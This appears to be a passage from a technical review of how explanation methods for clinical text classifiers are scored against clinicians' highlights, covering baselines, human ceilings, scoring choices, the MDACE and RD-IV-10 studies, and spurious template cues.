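An F1 of 0.40 is hard to interpret without knowing what a very bad and a very good explanation would score. Ten words chosen at random from the 200-word note would include, on average, one of the 20 words A highlighted. Precision would be 0.10, recall 0.05 and F1 about 0.07, so the method is far better than chance.

The random baseline depends heavily on how much of the text people highlighted. In ERASER, random scores had an AUPRC of 0.014 on long articles about clinical trials and 0.594 on short common-sense questions. Attention weights reached 0.506 on the articles. LIME scored higher on the questions, at 0.544, but that is below the random baseline for those questions.

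A random baseline's score also depends on the measure. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, random scores achieved a token F1 of 0.26 but a span-overlap F1 of only 0.07, presumably because random words rarely form phrases. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) matched their random baseline to the average number of tokens in the explanations they tested, which is necessary for a fair comparison.

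However, a method can easily beat random word selection. If 100 of the 200 are words like "the" and "with" that no clinician would mark, a method that avoids them and otherwise guesses has a precision of 0.20. That precision would be a better minimum for clinical notes.

The upper reference level is the human ceiling. B's F1 against A is 0.57, so the method has covered about two thirds of the distance from chance to B:

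$$\frac{0.40 - 0.07}{0.57 - 0.07} = 0.66$$

This slightly understates the method's performance, because B marked 15 words and the method could select only 10. If the method's next five words include two more that A marked, its F1 rises to 0.46. Choosing 15 words at random would also score slightly higher, at 0.09. The method's score would then be about three quarters of the way from the random score to B's.

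A benchmark for chest X-ray classifiers measured this kind of ceiling. It tested seven methods that produce heat maps of the areas that influenced the output. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as the reference, and three others independently outlined the same findings to show how well a human would score. The best heat-map method was on average 24% worse than the second group on IOU and 29% worse on hit rate, which only requires the most important point to fall inside the reference outline.

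The word "ceiling" is a little misleading, since a method can exceed it. If two clinicians mark the same evidence in different ways, a method can easily match one of them better than the other does. On consolidation, the heat maps' IOU was more than double that of the second group of radiologists. But on hit rate, the heat maps did not significantly outperform the radiologists on any of the ten findings.

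A ceiling can also be too high if each annotator is compared with a majority vote that includes their own marks, as DeYoung and colleagues did for several ERASER datasets. Each annotator then partly agrees with themselves, an advantage that no explanation method has. Comparing each annotator only with the others would remove this advantage.

### Scoring the three kinds of mark

Ordinary F1 treats a complete giveaway and a strong indication alike. If clinicians have graded their highlights, the researcher can give each grade a weight $w$ and calculate a weighted recall:

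$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\text{sum of } w \text{ over the highlights found}}{\text{sum of } w \text{ over all highlights}}$$

There is no established set of weights. The closest precedent is *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping*, in which clinicians graded phrases from 0 (unrelated to a condition) to 3 (a direct indicator of it). A phrase that was related to the condition but not a definite sign of it, such as a medication, got a 2. On that scale, a giveaway would have a weight of 3 and a strong indication a weight of 2. The difference would be bigger if the weights were the logarithms of the invented likelihood ratios, which were 6.2 for "antibiotics for pneumonia" and 2.1 for "consolidation", or roughly 3 to 1.

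Both choices are defensible, but they can favour different methods. Suppose a physician marks "pneumonia" as a giveaway and "consolidation", "productive cough" and "fever" as strong indications, and two methods select two words each:

| Weights (giveaway : strong indication) | Recall of "pneumonia", "7B" | Recall of "consolidation", "fever" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 : 2 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
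| 3 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Reporting recall separately for giveaways and strong indications is safer. Recall of giveaways matters more for coding old records, and recall of strong indications matters more for predicting pneumonia on admission.

Repeated mentions of the same giveaway should count as one piece of evidence. Suppose a discharge summary contains "pneumonia" five times and each of the three strong indications once. If each mention counts separately, a method that selects only the five mentions finds five of the eight highlights. A method that selects one mention, "consolidation" and "fever" finds only three, though its explanation is more informative. If the five mentions count as one, the first method finds one of four and the second finds three of four. The extra mentions should not lower precision either, since they are not errors.

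Cheng and colleagues' position-independent scores similarly count a selected word as correct if the same word occurs in a highlight anywhere in the chart. This raised one method's token F1 from 0.37 to 0.53 for hospital coding, where coders had stopped once they had enough evidence, but only from 0.37 to 0.41 for professional-fee coding, where coders had tried to mark everything. Much of the apparent error in hospital coding was probably correct evidence that the coders had not marked a second time.

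Matching by text alone can also give an explanation credit it doesn't deserve. Cheng and colleagues mention "hr", which can mean "heart rate" or "hour". Similarly, the "pneumonia" in "no family history of pneumonia" does not repeat the diagnosis. Ideally, a clinician should confirm which mentions refer to the same thing.

Ignoring position when matching tokens can also change how methods rank. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) tested the attention weights of two coding models, LAAT and PLM-ICD. LAAT had the higher token F1 when positions had to match (5.0% against 4.3%), but PLM-ICD scored higher when they did not (8.8% against 7.2%).

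Opposite-class indications should count as found only if their scores are negative. A procedure that drops negative scores, like Mihaila's, can never find them. Ranking words by absolute score is also wrong, because it treats +0.2 and −0.2 the same. The simplest solution is to check the words with the highest positive scores against the giveaways and strong indications, and the words with the most negative scores against the opposite-class indications.

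An alternative that needs no cut-off is to calculate the fraction of the total absolute score that falls on words whose highlight matches the sign of their score. Suppose "pneumonia" scores +0.5, "consolidation" +0.3, "normal" −0.1 and "7B" +0.1, and everything else scores zero. If the physician marked the first two as evidence for pneumonia and "normal" as evidence against it, the fraction is 0.9. If "normal" scored +0.1 instead, the fraction would be 0.8.

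Some methods cannot be tested this way because their scores are never negative. This is true of attention weights and of the gradient-based scores in Edin and colleagues' new method, AttInGrad, which takes the length of a vector and so discards the signs of its entries. It would be fairer to report that such a method has no signed score than to give it a zero. Other gradient methods keep the sign. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) uses one to show which words in a pathology report supported the predicted cancer type and which opposed it.

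### How the cut-off and the reference can reverse a result

Suppose we compare the method from the 200-word example, X, with a second method, Y. X's top 10 words include six that clinician A marked, and B marked all six too. Y's top 10 include two words that both clinicians marked, three that only A marked and three that only B marked. When each method selects 20 words, X selects eight of A's words and Y selects 11.

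| Reference highlights | Words selected | F1 of X | F1 of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| A | 20 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Union of A and B | 10 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Intersection of A and B | 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

X beats the other method with 10 words but loses to it with 20. The result also depends on how many clinicians must have marked a word for it to count, with X ahead if both are required and behind if one is enough. A researcher who tried all four options and published only one could recommend either method, so it is important to fix the rules before looking at the results.

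Small reversals in ranking also occur on real notes. Cheng and colleagues tested two taggers, extra layers trained to label each token as evidence or not. The more complex tagger had the higher token F1 (0.42 against 0.40) but the lower F1 for exact spans (0.26 against 0.27). Such gaps may be due to chance in training. When Edin and colleagues trained each of their models ten times with different random starting points, the F1 of attention weights on the standard model had a standard deviation of 0.05.

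How a researcher averages over notes also affects the score. Cheng and colleagues pooled all the tokens before calculating F1, which gives a note with 50 highlighted tokens ten times as much influence on recall as a note with five. Calculating F1 for each note and then averaging gives every note equal weight.

### Scoring against several clinicians without merging

With only two clinicians, a majority vote still requires a choice between the union and the intersection of their highlights, because a word that only one of them marked has exactly half the votes. Requiring at least half the votes gives the union, and requiring more than half gives the intersection.

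The researcher can avoid merging the highlights by scoring the method against each clinician separately and taking the mean. With 10 words selected, X has an F1 of 0.40 against A and 0.48 against B, averaging 0.44. Y has 0.33 and 0.40, averaging 0.37. The human ceiling is still 0.57, because that is how well A and B match each other.

Taking the best match instead of the average makes sense when clinicians read a note in different but equally good ways. A method that picks out only the stated diagnosis would then get full credit if one clinician did the same. But the best match tends to rise with the number of clinicians, even for random words, so the baseline and the ceiling must also be scored by best match.

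A third approach weights each word by the share of clinicians who marked it. Words that both A and B marked count 1, and words that only one marked count 0.5. The highlights have a total weight of 17.5, of which X covers 6 and Y covers 5. Using these weights in place of word counts gives an F1 of 0.44 for X and 0.36 for Y, almost the same as averaging. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* uses its weighted outlines of 100 photographs this way to score LIME's explanations pixel by pixel.

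However, weighting discards information about which words the same clinician marked. If A marked only findings and B marked only the diagnosis, the weights would be the same as if they had divided the same words between them at random. Scoring the explanation against each clinician's highlights separately would show the difference.

### When the classifier was wrong

Researchers also have to decide whether to include notes that the classifier got wrong. Cheng and colleagues scored the evidence for every code that the coders had assigned, even if the model had not predicted it. This is reasonable for a tool that helps coders find evidence, but it is a less convincing test of explanations, because a model that rejected a code may not have found any good evidence for an explanation to show.

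The chest X-ray benchmark's main results cover only images where the finding was present and the heat-map method outlined something, so that classification errors would not count against the heat maps. In one of their tests, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used only texts that the model had classified with high confidence, because explanations of uncertain predictions are often unclear.

Leaving out misclassified documents makes the scores easier to interpret. Edin and colleagues point out that an explanation of a misclassified document can look plausible only by ignoring the model's actual reasoning. Including these documents therefore penalises methods that accurately report bad reasoning. But a benchmark that leaves them out doesn't test explanations of wrong predictions.

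Excluding misclassified notes also complicates comparisons between classifiers. If one classifier is right on 90% of notes and another on 70%, the second one's explanations are probably scored on easier notes. Scoring both on the notes that both got right removes this advantage.

It seems best to report correct and incorrect predictions separately, and the three marks make the incorrect ones easier to score. Suppose the classifier predicts pneumonia for a patient who does not have it, and a physician has marked the note for the correct class, "not pneumonia". "Fever" and "productive cough" are then opposite-class indications, and an explanation of the wrong prediction should give them positive scores for pneumonia. If it gives positive scores to "7B" instead, it identifies no evidence for pneumonia that the physician would recognise.

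## How well do explanation methods match clinical experts' highlights?

The best explanations of medical coding models include at least one word of the coder's evidence about four times in five, but they rarely match it exactly. Large language models come closer to experts' highlights than the attention weights of coding models do, but their task is easier. They only have to find words that support a given diagnosis, whereas an explanation of a classifier has to identify the words that led to a particular output.

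### Explanations of coding models

Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, tested explanations on the MDACE dataset, in which professional coders highlighted the evidence for billing codes. The test set had 61 discharge summaries from the hospital-coding charts, with 586 highlights. The classifiers came from Edin and colleagues, who had tried to get plausible explanations from a model trained without highlights.

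Part of their solution was AttInGrad, which multiplies a token's attention weight by a gradient score:

$$\text{score}_i = a_i \times \lVert x_i \odot g_i \rVert$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention weight of token $i$, $x_i$ is its embedding and $g_i$ is the gradient. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying $x_i$ and $g_i$ number by number, and the bars give the length of the resulting vector, which is the token's gradient score. A token gets a high AttInGrad score only if its attention weight and gradient score are both high. Suppose a comma has an attention weight of 0.30 and a gradient score of 0.1, while "pneumonia" has 0.20 and 0.9. Attention alone would rank the comma first, but AttInGrad gives it 0.03 and "pneumonia" 0.18.

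The other part was training. A model that reacts to irrelevant tokens will have them in its explanations, so Edin and colleagues tried three ways to make it less sensitive to them: penalising large gradients, training on small but deliberately harmful changes to the embeddings, and masking tokens.

According to Beckh and colleagues, AttInGrad outperformed the other gradient-based methods and methods that alter the text on both plausibility and faithfulness. They also point out that the approach still relies on some highlights, because Edin and colleagues used them to choose the score above which a token counts as evidence.

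Beckh and colleagues compared the best model trained with the gradient penalty with the best "supervised" model, whose training had pushed its attention weights towards the coders' highlights. They sorted the explanations by how closely they matched. Suppose a coder has highlighted only "pneumonia" in the invented note:

| Explanation | Type of match |
|---|---|
| "pneumonia" | exact |
| "antibiotics", "pneumonia" | proximate: every highlight is found, and any extra tokens are within 10 tokens |
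| "fever", "pneumonia" | partial: there is some overlap, but "fever" is too far away |
| "consolidation" | none |
| no token above the threshold | empty |

The supervised model's explanations overlapped with the highlights in about 80% of the 586 cases. Exact matches were much less common, and empty explanations were rare. Two members of the team with basic medical knowledge read the explanations that had no overlap. In 46% of these cases, they found a counterpart to every highlighted word, such as "obese" for "obesity". Counting those cases as correct would raise the 80% to nearly 90%.

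The model trained without highlights did almost as well. Its explanations had the same type of match as the supervised model's in 74% of cases, though fewer matched exactly and more missed completely.

These figures include codes that the model did not predict. The supervised model predicted only 374 of the 586, so at least about 95 of the explanations that overlapped with the highlights were for codes it did not predict.

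So many codes were rejected partly because MDACE's coders had coded the charts from scratch, while the models were trained on the hospital's original codes. Li and colleagues tested a standard coding model, PLM-ICD, on the same hospital stays with both sets of codes. Of the eight codes to which it gave the highest probabilities for each stay, 78% were correct according to the original codes, but only 55% according to MDACE's.

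The test leaves out codes that the model wrongly predicted, because nobody had highlighted evidence for them. A coder using such a system would also see explanations for these codes, and would need them to notice the errors.

Higher confidence did not always mean a closer match. The supervised model's average probability was 0.61 for codes with exact matches, 0.69 for partial matches and 0.47 for complete misses. Models were more likely to have missed the code when explanations were short, with few words passing the threshold, possibly because a code the model gives a low probability also gets low scores throughout the note.

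Exact matches were often well-defined terms such as "anemia", "osteoarthritis" and "hypertension". Both models handled abbreviations but failed on "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" (too much bilirubin in the blood), which splits into nine tokens when written in capitals. Varied wording may also make a code harder for the models. In MDACE, the 133 highlights for ordinary high blood pressure use only 8 different wordings, while the 20 for a history of smoking use 19.

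The models also tended to select more text than the coders had. Some explanations included "hypertension" from four places in a note, or added the drug "acyclovir" to "shingles", the disease it treats. Beckh and colleagues doubt that a drug should count as evidence, because it may have more than one use and because a drug given after the diagnosis doesn't explain that diagnosis.

### Language models that look for evidence

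Li and colleagues built a denser collection of highlights, RD-IV-10, from 150 discharge summaries in a newer version of MIMIC. An annotator with a medical degree saw the codes the hospital had assigned and highlighted all the text supporting each one, including drugs and indirect signs. This produced 2.4 highlights per code, twice as many as in MDACE. The highlights averaged 5.4 tokens, compared with 2.1 in MDACE. About 8% of the codes had no supporting text.

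Li and colleagues compared these highlights with evidence from three kinds of source on 64 of the summaries. From each of three coding models, they took the 200 tokens with the highest attention weights for each code. They also used existing annotations that link phrases in the same summaries to standard medical terms, and converted those terms to diagnosis codes. Finally, they gave language models a note, one code and its description, and asked for the exact passages related to the code.

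| Source of the evidence | Tokens selected | Highlighted tokens among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 27,639 | 5,881 | 21% | 51% | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 | 28,800 | 5,588 | 19% | 49% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57,708 | 7,109 | 12% | 62% | 0.21 |
| Linked medical terms | 5,629 | 540 | 10% | 5% | 0.06 |
| Attention in LAAT | 160,732 | 4,266 | 3% | 37% | 0.05 |
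| Attention in PLM-ICD | 173,633 | 3,975 | 2% | 32% | 0.04 |
| Attention in CAML | 150,968 | 2,493 | 2% | 22% | 0.03 |

Li and colleagues conclude that language models' evidence is the closest to human experts'. Llama 3.3 did almost as well as the best Gemini model, and hospitals can run Llama on their own computers without sending patients' notes to another company. The linked terms would probably have scored higher if the two coding schemes had agreed. In one note, for example, every "fall" was linked to the code for repeated falls, while the hospital had used a code for slipping or tripping.

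The F1 scores are biased against the attention weights, because a method that has to select 200 tokens per code can't have high precision. Even if LAAT's selection had included every highlighted token, its F1 would have been only 0.13. But Gemini 2 Flash also did better than LAAT in the other columns, selecting about a sixth as many tokens and still finding more of the highlighted ones.

A fairer test used 50 tokens per code and only the 50 most common codes. PLM-ICD had an F1 of 0.08 and Gemini 2 Flash had 0.29. Based on PLM-ICD's precision and recall, a perfect choice of 50 tokens would also have scored about 0.29, so the 50-token limit alone does not explain PLM-ICD's low score.

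PLM-ICD used the tokens it attended to. When Li and colleagues reduced each note to the 200 tokens with the highest attention weights, the model's precision fell by about 10% on the common codes and 25% on the full set of codes.

Gemini's score is not evidence of why PLM-ICD, or any other classifier, assigned a code, because Gemini was given the code in advance and had no access to the classifier. Its passages could help a coder check a prediction, but they would look just as good if the classifier had reached the right code by a shortcut.

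Gemini 2 Flash came closer to the highlights when the prompt included examples of them. Li and colleagues tried this with the five most frequent codes, taking examples from five summaries for each:

| Code | What the example highlights contain | Token F1 without examples | Token F1 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | names of the condition | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| High blood fats | names of the condition | 0.50 | 0.67 |
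| Long-term use of anticoagulants | drugs, doses, reasons for treatment | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Atrial fibrillation | names of the condition, a heart drug, other findings | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Type 2 diabetes | names of the condition, blood test results | 0.36 | 0.44 |

For high blood pressure, precision rose from 17% to 48%, while recall hardly changed (59% and 61%). Gemini could already find most of the evidence, and the examples mainly helped it leave out irrelevant text.

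Some of the examples also broke the coding system's rules. The highlights for anticoagulants include "aspirin" and "Plavix", which act on platelets and have their own codes. Gemini's improvement on this code may come partly from copying the annotator's mistake.

### What training on highlights achieves

Metzner and colleagues tested whether training a model on experts' highlights makes its explanations match those highlights better. They used classifiers that predict from pathology reports which of 69 places in the body a cancer started in. They trained one version of each classifier on 87,252 reports. They trained a second on the same reports plus 96,679 highlights from registry specialists, each presented as a short document with the correct label. As a control, they trained a third with the highlights replaced by the same number of full reports.

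The table gives the results on 22,012 test reports. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each cancer site, so rare sites count as much as common ones.

| Training data | Basic model: accuracy | Basic model: macro F1 | Model with phrase-level attention: accuracy | Model with phrase-level attention: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |
| Reports and highlights | 88.8% | 0.571 | 90.4% | 0.617 |
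| Reports and more reports | 90.3% | 0.611 | 90.8% | 0.625 |

Adding reports helped both models more than adding highlights did. The difference was large for the basic model but small for the other, where highlights improved macro F1 about 70% as much as extra reports did. When Metzner and colleagues added only 100 to 1,000 highlights for ten common cancer sites, overall performance usually fell slightly. They recommend having annotators label new reports if the aim is accuracy.

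Earlier trials used the highlights more directly. In one, the model predicted which tokens a specialist had highlighted. In another, the highlights controlled where part of the model could attend. Both did worse than adding the highlights as extra documents.

Metzner and colleagues also measured how much the words with the highest attention weights overlapped with the specialists' highlights in 2,446 test reports, but only for the model with phrase-level attention. Overlap was highest after training on reports and highlights, but the improvement was slight. Training on additional reports gave similar overlap for attention to single words but lower overlap for attention to phrases.

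Overlap was lowest after training on highlights alone. The highlights are short and nearly all of their words are relevant, so training only on them does little to teach a model to ignore the rest of a report.

A language model can produce the training highlights instead of people. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2 Flash highlight about 122,000 summaries, then trained PLM-ICD to assign the right codes and to direct its attention to Gemini's highlights. With 50 tokens per code, F1 against the human highlights rose from 0.095 to 0.106, and the model's coding performance stayed almost the same.

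Li and colleagues got a much larger effect by replacing the classifier with a tagger, which labels each passage with the code it supports or with no code. They trained it on 5,000 of the summaries Gemini highlighted. Its exact-span F1 was 0.27, compared with 0.04 for PLM-ICD and 0.18 for Gemini, although Gemini had a higher token F1 (0.29 against 0.22). Gemini sometimes missed a mention of a disease, while the tagger had learned from thousands of notes to label such mentions consistently.

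The tagger was worse at coding than PLM-ICD, with a macro F1 of 0.53 compared with 0.61. Its highlights are more closely tied to its codes than attention weights are, because it finds codes by marking passages. But the highlights don't explain why it marked one passage and not another.

In all three studies, training on highlights brought explanations closer to the experts' choices, but usually not by much. Beckh and colleagues found that the gradient penalty worked nearly as well, and Metzner and colleagues found the same for additional reports. A team that already has highlights for testing may as well train on some of them, as long as it keeps the training and test sets separate. Collecting thousands more just for training seems hard to justify.

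### Studies with a different yardstick

Two other recent studies of explanations for medical text did not use experts' highlights as the standard. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could explain the decisions of another model, which classified published medical studies by whether they were methodologically rigorous.

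GPT-4o first masked each token in turn to test how this changed the classifier's output. In each of ten further rounds, it chose 10 to 30 combinations of tokens to mask. It then scored every token based on all the results. One version used only the tokens' positions, while the other also used the tokens themselves and the criteria for a rigorous study.

Zhou and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the scores by masking tokens in score order and recording how far the classifier's probability moved in the expected direction. Over 200 documents, the average was 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for Integrated Gradients, but only 0.025 and 0.029 for the two versions of GPT-4o. GPT-4o also scored "pilot" as a sign of rigour, contrary to the other two methods and the criteria, and cost about a dollar per document.

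GPT-4o is an old model, and Zhou and colleagues tried only one basic procedure, so newer models may do much better. Still, the result contrasts with Gemini's success with diagnosis codes. A language model can use its medical knowledge to find evidence for pneumonia, but that knowledge is of limited help in predicting how a particular classifier's output changes when a word is removed. GPT-4o scored almost the same whether or not it saw the words and the criteria.

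In the other study, on German applications for care benefits, Şerbetci and colleagues also removed tokens in order of importance and measured how quickly predictions got worse. The most faithful method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer so that the total stays the same. Integrated Gradients was a distant second.

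Şerbetci and colleagues used human judgement later, when they combined the explanations of many applications into lists of important phrases. A team member rated the top 20 phrases for each of seven outcomes, such as mobility or the overall need for care, as belonging to that outcome, belonging to another or irrelevant. These ratings measure plausibility for a whole collection of documents instead of a single decision, and the rater saw only phrases that a method had already chosen.

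When Şerbetci and colleagues gave extra weight to phrases that mattered for only one outcome, the rater accepted 87% of the phrases from Integrated Gradients and 86% of those from relevance propagation. But removing tokens in the order of the combined Integrated Gradients list affected the predictions about as much as removing them at random, so the model did not especially depend on the phrases that looked right to the rater.

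### Which methods lead, and how far from the ceiling?

The six studies can't be combined into a single ranking of methods, because none of them tested AttInGrad on RD-IV-10 or language models on MDACE. AttInGrad is the strongest method for explaining a coding model on MDACE, and language models clearly outperform attention weights on RD-IV-10. Neither Beckh and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested SHAP or LIME, the methods that practitioners most often say they use. Beckh and colleagues consider LIME and a common version of SHAP too slow for coding, where notes are long and have many possible codes.

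Results for attention weights depend heavily on the set-up. Edin and colleagues found a token F1 of 0.37 on MDACE, while the best result for ordinary PLM-ICD on RD-IV-10 was about 0.10. But Edin and colleagues had replaced the model's attention layer with a more stable kind and tuned the threshold on highlighted notes, and MDACE's highlights are shorter than RD-IV-10's. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap, so the two scores don't show that attention explains one dataset better than the other.

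RD-IV-10 includes an estimate of the human ceiling. A second annotator with a medical degree marked some of the codes in 13 summaries, and the two annotators' token F1 was 0.53. Gemini 2 Flash scored 0.30, a little over half of that. When given examples, it reached 0.54 for high blood pressure and 0.67 for high blood fats, but these codes are easy, and two people would probably also agree on them more than average.

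The ceiling is uncertain, partly because it is based on only 13 summaries. The annotators also differed in how much they marked. The second marked about 80% of the tokens that the first had marked, but the first had marked only 44% of the second's. The first annotator's highlights are the ground truth for the whole collection, so the ground truth probably lacks a lot of valid evidence. In one note about an inflamed scrotum, the annotator overlooked "right scrotal fluctuance", a sign of fluid under the skin. Gemini picked it out, which the score treats as an error.

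MDACE has no proper ceiling for explanation methods' scores. The nearest substitute is the coders' agreement in their practice round, an alpha of 0.53 on three charts, which is only roughly comparable to an F1. If 0.53 is about right as a ceiling, the 0.37 for attention weights is already more than two thirds of it.

### Would the results hold for diagnosis?

The MDACE results depend on what professional coders consider sufficient evidence for a bill. Metzner and colleagues' highlights came from cancer registry specialists, who also assign codes. The RD-IV-10 annotators had medical training, but like the other two groups, they weren't diagnosing patients. They already knew the codes and looked for text to support them.

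This probably makes the explanations look better than they would in a test of diagnostic reasoning. Terms such as "anemia" and "hypertension", which were typical of the exact matches on MDACE, directly indicate the corresponding codes. A method can do well by finding the name of the disease, and would rarely be tested on whether it can link a fever, a cough and an abnormal X-ray to pneumonia.

RD-IV-10 hints at how much harder that might be. With examples in the prompt, Gemini did best on the two codes whose example highlights were all names of the condition. On the three codes whose examples also included drugs or other findings, its F1 was between 0.44 and 0.48. For diabetes, those findings included a blood sugar reading and a test of average blood sugar over recent months, both closer to the evidence a physician would use. The evidence is limited, because the comparison covers only five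 codes and each of those three was tested on fewer than 20 notes.

The two collections also differ on whether medications count as evidence. An explanation that selects "acyclovir" for shingles would normally lose credit on MDACE, where the coder could mark only the name of the disease, but might well gain credit on RD-IV-10, where the annotator also marked medications.

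## What does a mismatch with the highlights show?

If a coding model relied on "acyclovir" to predict shingles but the coder marked only "shingles", an explanation that correctly selects "acyclovir" gets the same score as one that selects a word the model ignored. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni raised this objection to Mohseni and Ragan's benchmark of annotated newsgroup posts, arguing that a mismatch may be due to a poor explanation method, an inaccurate model, or a model that reasons differently from people. Incomplete highlights are a fourth possible cause. DeYoung and colleagues point out that human rationales should be enough to support a label but may not include all the evidence for it.

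Suppose a physician has highlighted only "consolidation" and "pneumonia" in the note from Ward 7B. Each cause could then produce a mismatch:

| Cause | Word the classifier relied on | Top word in the explanation | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor explanation | "consolidation" | "shows" | the explanation method |
| Poor model | "7B" | "7B" | the classifier |
| Sound model that uses other evidence | "antibiotics" | "antibiotics" | nothing |
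| Incomplete highlights | "fever" | "fever" | the highlights |

The top word is not highlighted in any of the four cases, but only the first explanation is wrong about the classifier. Asking the physician about these words helps in some cases. She would probably accept "fever" as evidence she had left out, call "antibiotics" a consequence of the diagnosis, and reject "7B" and "shows". But she can't tell that the classifier relied on "7B" and ignored "shows", because that is a fact about the classifier.

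### A classifier that relies on a template

A match can also mislead. Suppose a team trains a pneumonia classifier on 1,000 notes from each of two hospitals. Hospital A specialises in lung disease, and 80% of its notes are pneumonia cases, compared with 10% at Hospital B. Hospital A's software also starts every note with "Seen and examined today", which never appears at Hospital B. The classifier learns to use only this phrase, returning a pneumonia probability of 0.80 when it is present and 0.10 when it is absent. It correctly classifies 800 of Hospital A's notes and 900 of Hospital B's, so its accuracy is 85%.

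Here is one of Hospital A's notes:

> Seen and examined today. 68-year-old woman with fever and cough. X-ray shows consolidation. Treated for pneumonia.

A physician highlights "fever", "cough", "consolidation" and "pneumonia". A faithful explanation selects the four words of the template, none of which the physician highlighted, so its F1 is zero. A false explanation that selects "fever", "shows", "consolidation" and "pneumonia" has an F1 of 0.75. Someone who picked the explanation that better matches the highlights would pick the false one and get no warning that the classifier will miss every case of pneumonia at a hospital without the template.

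Real classifiers are rarely this bad, but *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) lists note templates, section headers, repeated boilerplate and separators among the signals that a model trained on clinical notes may exploit. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the notes come from two places, using 4,405 passages about patients' social history from the University of Washington and MIMIC. Drug abuse was recorded in 41.1% of the Washington passages and 19.8% of those from MIMIC, probably because the two sets of notes were sampled differently.

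Ding and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier of drug abuse with one that makes a prediction as if the passage came from each source in turn, then takes a weighted average. They trained both on data in which drug abuse was more common at Washington, and then varied this imbalance in the test data. When many more of the positive test passages came from MIMIC, the ordinary classifier's AUPRC was 0.02 to 0.06 lower than the other's. When the imbalance towards Washington was even greater than in training, it was 0.01 to 0.02 higher. This would be expected if the ordinary classifier relied partly on recognising the source from the wording. The differences are small, though, so it must also have used a lot of genuine evidence of drug abuse.

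### Using only accurate models

Scoring explanations only for accurate models would remove some bad models, but it would not fully answer the objection, because an accurate model can still rely on bad evidence. The template classifier is 85% accurate, and it is right about every pneumonia case from Hospital A, so limiting the test to correct predictions would not exclude the note above. A classifier can also be accurate because the label has leaked into its input.

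Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) show in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* that equally accurate classifiers can differ greatly in how well their explanations match expert annotations. They used chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the findings. Starting from one classifier, they trained one copy so that its heat maps fell inside the outlines and another so that they fell outside. For an enlarged heart and central chest area, both copies had an AUC of 0.87, meaning that they scored a random positive case above a random negative one 87% of the time. The hottest point of the heat map was inside the outline in 93% of images for the first copy and in none for the second. The explanation method was the same for both, so a benchmark based on the outlines would have given it an excellent or a terrible score depending on the copy.

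Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks mainly evaluate the model, or the model and the explanation method together. Their experiment doesn't quite show that the two copies relied on different parts of the image. The training acted directly on the heat maps, so it may have changed them more than it changed what the classifier used. Either way, the score was not a fair test of the explanation method, despite the high accuracy.

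A stricter version of the reply would require accuracy on notes from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training data. The template classifier would fail that test, but a sound model that relies on "antibiotics" would pass, and its faithful explanations would still be marked down for not matching the highlights. The stricter rule also excludes the models and predictions that most need explaining. Jacovi and Goldberg object to using correct labels in tests of faithfulness because an explanation method should work on wrong predictions too.

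### Comparing methods on one model

Another reply is to compare several explanation methods on the same model, notes and highlights. If SHAP scores higher than LIME, the methods must account for at least part of the difference. But this doesn't show that SHAP is more faithful to the model.

Suppose one method always lists medical terms, whatever the classifier does, and has an F1 of 0.60 on every note. A faithful method has an F1 of 0.80 on notes where the classifier used clinical evidence and zero on the others. If the classifier used clinical evidence in a share $p$ of the notes, the faithful method wins only if

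$$0.80\,p > 0.60, \quad \text{that is, } p > 0.75$$

Comparing explanations with clinicians' highlights identifies the faithful explanation method only if the classifier mostly uses the evidence that clinicians marked. A researcher would already need a faithful explanation to know whether it does.

The choice of method matters because different methods can produce lists with little in common. When Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues compared the top-20 lists of five methods, the average Jaccard overlap between two methods was 0.27. At that overlap, two lists of 20 distinct words each would share about eight or nine. So if one method's list matched a clinician's 20 highlighted words perfectly, another's list would typically include fewer than half of them.

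The overlap figures come from only five of the 5,000 medical abstracts that the model classified, one for each category. The researchers chose abstracts that the model had classified correctly and that contained clear clinical terms, so the methods could well disagree more on ordinary ones. Average overlap was highest for the abstract on cancer (0.33), where all five methods selected "metastatic", and lowest for the one on general conditions (0.17), where no word was on all five lists. The model was also far worse at recognising general conditions, finding only 6% of those abstracts. The researchers infer that methods agree more where the model performs better, which is plausible, but one abstract per category is very weak evidence.

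*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) used a much larger sample. It compared attention weights with gradient scores for five predictions, such as whether a patient would die within a year or return to hospital after a knee operation. In recurrent networks, the average rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.24 to 0.49. The study also replaced the attention weights of trained networks with weights from a simple word-counting model. AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for deaths and rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for knee operations. The new weights could be very different from the old, so one set might match a physician's highlights much better than the other even though the predictions were about equally good.

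### Using highlights to audit a model

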